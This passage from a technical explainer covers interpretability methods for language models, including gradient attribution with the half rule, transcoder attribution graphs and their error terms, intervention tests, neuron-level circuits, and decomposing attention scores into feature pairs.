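| Ordinary gradient times input | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Ordinary slopes credit each factor with the whole product, as in Ancona and colleagues' product example. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this happens in a gated MLP. They write Swish(g) as g × σ(g), where σ is the sigmoid, and freeze only σ(g), which leaves a constant times g × u. Both g and u are linear in the input, so gradient times input gives twice the output. The doubling compounds, so a path through three gated MLPs would count eight times.

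The half rule, from layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the gradient by two at each such multiplication, which restores completeness with a single backward pass. For the plain product with a zero baseline, it gives the same parts as Shapley values, because the whole 12 is a joint term.

Golden instead holds all of Swish(g) fixed, so u gets all the credit. This choice can change how much credit each token gets. Suppose attention has brought information from two tokens to one position, and in one neuron g depends only on the first token and u only on the second. Golden's method credits the neuron's output entirely to the second token, while the half rule gives each token half. Under both methods, the credits add up exactly to the neuron's output. Removing either token's information from this neuron would make its output zero.

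Attention's output is also a product of two terms, the attention weights and the values. Both Golden and Arora et al. hold the attention weights fixed and attribute the whole product to the values, so a token that affects the output only by changing the attention weights gets a contribution of zero.

### Transcoders

Giving each token a single number also leaves out the intermediate steps. If a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, you can't tell from a large number on "Dallas" whether the model first identified the state as Texas. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing such steps in language models made by Anthropic.

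Ameisen and colleagues first replace the MLPs, whose individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, with transcoders. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input using units called features. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and each active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the output. Training penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at a time, and many features correspond to a recognizable concept. In the version they prefer, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

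Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, they used 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test prompts were all ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

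### Deriving one edge

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisors. The only remaining nonlinearities are the activation functions of the features. The direct effect of one feature on another's pre-activation is therefore linear, and it takes three steps to compute. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, give the simplest form, for transcoders that write to only one layer:

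1. The source feature s has activation a and decoder vector d, so it adds a × d to the residual stream.
2. The frozen attention and normalization steps carry this vector to the target feature's layer and position. Together they multiply it by a matrix J.
3. The target feature t multiplies what arrives by its encoder vector e.

The edge from s to t is therefore

edge = a × (e · J d)

For a cross-layer transcoder, one sums the results over all the layers that s writes to before t. J includes every route through attention and the residual stream, but not routes through other MLPs, because those pass through other features and appear as separate edges.

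Suppose the source has activation 3 and decoder vector (1, 2), so it writes (3, 6). An attention head with a weight of 0.5 copies this to the target's position as (1.5, 3). If the target's encoder vector is (2, 1), the edge is 3 + 3 = 6. If the other edges add up to −4, the target's pre-activation is 2, so the target is active. If the head's weight were 0.25 on another prompt, the edge would be 3, the pre-activation −1, and the target inactive, even if the source and the other edges stayed the same.

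Each feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges plus any bias. An attribution graph is the network of all these edges, from the token embeddings through the features to the logits. A graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behavior explained by 20%.

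Because its pre-activation is additive, a feature is also limited in what it can detect in one step. Suppose a feature receives a separate contribution from each of two numbers to be added. Its pre-activation then passes the four-point test, so the values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't take its input directly from features for single numbers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features for combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, which then feed into features for the sum.

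### Error terms

A transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP perfectly, so the graph needs an error term at each layer and position, equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's. With these terms included as constants, every activation and logit matches the original model's on the prompt being analyzed. An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method doesn't explain what produced the error.

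The error terms make the match exact by construction, however good the transcoder is. If a transcoder always output zero, the error terms would contain the MLPs' entire output and the sum would still be exact. The graph's usefulness therefore depends on how much of the influence flows through features. In one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output through features alone with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with single-layer transcoders. In the graph for an obfuscated request to write malware, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, nearly all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had caused the refusal.

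Error terms correct the model's values but not its slopes. If the input to the original MLP changed, its output would change too, but the error term would stay the same. The corrected model can therefore match the original exactly on the prompt and still respond differently to an intervention.

### Testing graphs by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the results with their graphs. For the sum 36 + 59, they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

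Over many pairs of features in the 18-layer model, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of turning the first feature off. When the same changes were made in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the directions of their effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be identical. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

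This is decent evidence for short chains of steps but weak evidence for long ones. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and picked the range of layers with the largest effect. They also kept the attention weights at their original values, so the tests couldn't detect effects that a feature has by redirecting attention.

An exact edge can also capture only a small part of a feature's effect. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the open model Qwen-3 14B continues with "an" because it is about to write "accountant". They found features for the planned word, and setting these to zero made the correct "an" less likely. In models that had failed to produce "an", multiplying the features by five made it much more likely. When they froze all other features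 to leave only direct effects, setting the planning features to zero reduced the likelihood of "an" by less, and multiplying them lowered it as often as it raised it. Much of the effect apparently passes through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

The error terms exist because transcoder features only approximate the model. Arora and colleagues avoid them by using the MLP's own neurons as the nodes. They freeze the normalization divisors, the attention weights and the sigmoid inside each gated activation, and apply the half rule to products. They then multiply the resulting gradient by each neuron's activation, or by the change in that activation from a comparison prompt.

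They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and the score is the difference between the two. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons and 40 other pairs for testing. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the score remained. They also set only the chosen neurons to their averages to see whether the score disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, comparable to those with learned features.

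Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after its last layer of weights mixes the neurons together. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which would push training toward giving individual neurons distinct roles.

The relevance rules also ranked neurons better than integrated gradients did, using one backward pass instead of ten. But this advantage may not extend to larger components. On a benchmark for finding the attention heads and whole MLPs responsible for a task, the average error was 0.08 for the relevance rules, 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for a random choice. A method that uses ordinary gradients without freezing anything also scored 0.08.

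To compare neurons with transcoders on a reasoning task, Arora and colleagues traced how a model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons, picked 23 with especially clear descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

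These interventions are stronger evidence than an exact sum, because they run the original model. The case study is less convincing than the agreement test because it relied on selection by hand, and 257 neurons is still a lot to interpret for one short question.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, it is unclear what transcoders add. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion weights. They found that many features nearly copy a single neuron, with encoder and decoder directions that almost match the neuron's input and output weights. In the later layers, these features usually account for over half of all feature activity, although they make up a much smaller share of the features.

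They also compared each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP it replaces, on a scale where 1 means the slopes are proportional and 0 means they are unrelated. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. In attribution graphs, the edges into and out of a feature represent the MLP's response to its input, so these scores affect how far the edges can be trusted. Even the full transcoder's score is low, and an error term can't correct the mismatch in slopes.

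Features that aren't copies of neurons also depend more on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared in both runs were copies of neurons. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, which is close to 20,480, the layer's neuron count when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

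Transcoders were still better at detecting specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 such phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. Transcoders also reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original when the researchers kept only the most active neurons and trained one linear map to correct the output. Without that map, neurons did worse on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found.

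The comparison covers base models and transcoders for single layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at only two cross-layer transcoders, in small models, and call those results preliminary. They also compared slopes, not the effects of larger interventions. The results are a good reason to include neurons as a baseline, but they don't settle whether the features in Ameisen and colleagues' much larger transcoders are faithful to the model.

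### What a frozen graph leaves out

Transcoder graphs and neuron graphs both omit inactive units, because an activation of zero gives an edge weight of zero. But an inactive unit can matter if something turned it off, as happens to the ReLU inside the saturating neuron at (1, 1). Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires knowing why the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues needed a baseline to find this out, so they compared the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

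The most serious omission is why attention went where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give this example:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", the graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This is correct but unhelpful, because the frozen attention weights record that the model attended to "Sally" but not why it chose that word over others. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that the model answered B because it attended to the letter B, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say the graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

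### Explaining the attention weights

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover part of the missing explanation. Before the softmax, the attention score between two positions is a product: the query position's residual stream, times a fixed matrix, times the key position's residual stream. If each stream is a sum of features, a bias and an error, the product expands into one term for each pair. With 2 + 1 on the query side and 3 + 4 on the key side, for example,

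3 × 7 = (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (1 × 4) = 21

This split is exact. Each term stays with its pair of features, like a joint term, so there is no need to choose between freezing one factor and halving. But the split produces many terms, since 100 features on each side form 10,000 pairs.

The method must also identify which attention heads carried an edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers an edge crosses, so Kamath and colleagues use features of the residual stream at every layer, and each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear.

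In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads matched query features on the second "Aunt" with two kinds of features on "Sally", those for names in general and those for the name of an aunt or uncle. An earlier head had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by matching a first name with the title before it. To test the role of the aunt-or-uncle features, the researchers turned them down only where the important heads compute their attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

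They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this effect. They suspect that other heads take over when the first ones stop attending, as in the OR pattern that backup heads produce. When they froze the attention weights of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads that fetched the letter B responded to a "correct answer" feature on that option's tokens. Reducing this feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. This result supplies the step missing from the earlier graph.

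The pairs explain a token's attention score, but the softmax makes its attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores too. With two tokens, a score of 5 gets over 99% of the attention if the other score is 0, but only half if the other score is also 5. Explaining why a head attended to one token may therefore require knowing why it didn't attend to the rest. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand.

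Other work analyzes attention without learned dictionaries of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few directions in the residual stream that make a head attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts and measures how much of the attention score those parts leave unexplained. These methods are not yet standard in available software. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing attribution graphs. It still freezes the attention weights, and they list explaining those weights as an important next step.
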